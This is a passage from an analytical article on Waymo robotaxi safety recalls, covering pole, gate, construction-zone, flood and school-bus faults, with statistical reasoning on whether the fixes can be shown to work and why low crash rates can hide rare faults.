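In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both collisions came from a single rare situation, so counting them reveals almost nothing about how often that situation occurs.

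In May 2024, a car in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes the unsafe region unusually clearly. A collision could occur only if all four of these conditions held:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
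- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would make the car steer away.

Waymo changed both the software and the map. Adding the missing road edges removes the first condition wherever the pole is mapped correctly, even if the perception system still scores it wrongly. The software update is also meant to cover poles that the map leaves out.

Collisions with gates and chains were more frequent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo reported, from December 2022 to December 2024. The last was on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the final update, and the filing doesn't state whether that car already had it.

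In a more recent recall, a fault returned in a different form. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. As with the school buses, a rule that was sensible in other situations could override a more important one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June.

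The table shows how long each filing could have observed the fleet after the fix was complete.

| Fault | Failures listed up to the end of the rollout | Days from end of rollout to filing | Failures listed after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 2 collisions | 35 | None |
| Utility pole | 1 collision | 4 | None |
| Gates and chains | 16 collisions | 137 | None |
| School buses, recalled fault only | 12 citations | 23 | None |
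| Freeway construction zones | 13 entries | 3 | None |

One earlier collision with a utility pole and four days without another don't show whether the fix worked. Even with equal exposure before and after, a single collision would come before the fix half the time by chance. The earlier period was also certain to include a collision, because one prompted the fix. Three days are far too short to judge the construction-zone update. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu, reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars had entered closed sections. The article doesn't date those entries, so they may have happened before the update.

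Only the collisions with gates and chains are numerous enough for a useful test. By calendar time, 15% of the period came after the rollout, so if nothing changed, the chance that all 16 collisions would come before it is 6.9%. But the fleet was growing, from 444 vehicles in the recall for the pickup to 672 in the one for the pole and 1,212 in the one for gates. If the cars met gates twice as often per day after the rollout, 27% of those encounters would have come after it, and the chance would fall to 0.7%. That would be strong evidence that the update helped, provided that the filing would have listed any later collision. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

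On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but drove on into danger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods on the same day. This was a functional restriction in the sense of ISO 21448 and did not change how the software responded to deep water. In May, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

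### A low crash rate with an unsafe region inside it

Waymo told FOX 7 that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Its statement included neither the number of crashes nor a margin of error. Even if the figure is accurate, it would reveal little about the recalled school bus fault, because crash rates don't count illegal passes that hit nobody, and Waymo reports no collisions from that fault.

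A hypothetical example shows how little illegal passes of stopped buses could affect crash figures, even if some caused collisions. At two million miles a week, the fleet drives 104 million miles a year. If human drivers would injure one pedestrian per million miles, a fleet 12 times as safe would injure about nine a year. If the cars also illegally passed 100 stopped buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injured a child, that would add 0.1 injuries a year, or about 1% of the total. Nobody could detect a doubling of these passes in the yearly crash figures.

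The illegal passes may still deserve priority, because the victims would be children and a fix may be cheap. But waiting for crashes to reveal the fault would take too long. NHTSA counted 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses nationwide between 2014 and 2023, fewer than four a year. For a single fleet, illegal passes per encounter are a far more practical measure.

They would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers, who pass stopped buses too. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the bus in Austin, including one of Waymo's. The district's police told FOX 7 that they had issued more than 7,000 citations, 24 of them to Waymo, but that about 98% of those cited in the first semester were not cited again.

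That last comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the police mail citations to a vehicle's registered owner and Waymo owns a fleet. A company with hundreds of cars would collect several citations even if each car drove like an average person's. Comparing raw totals favors Waymo, since most vehicles in Austin are not Waymo's. Waymo received about 0.3% of the citations. If both totals cover the same months, its cars passed stopped buses less often per encounter than other vehicles did only if they accounted for more than 0.3% of all encounters.
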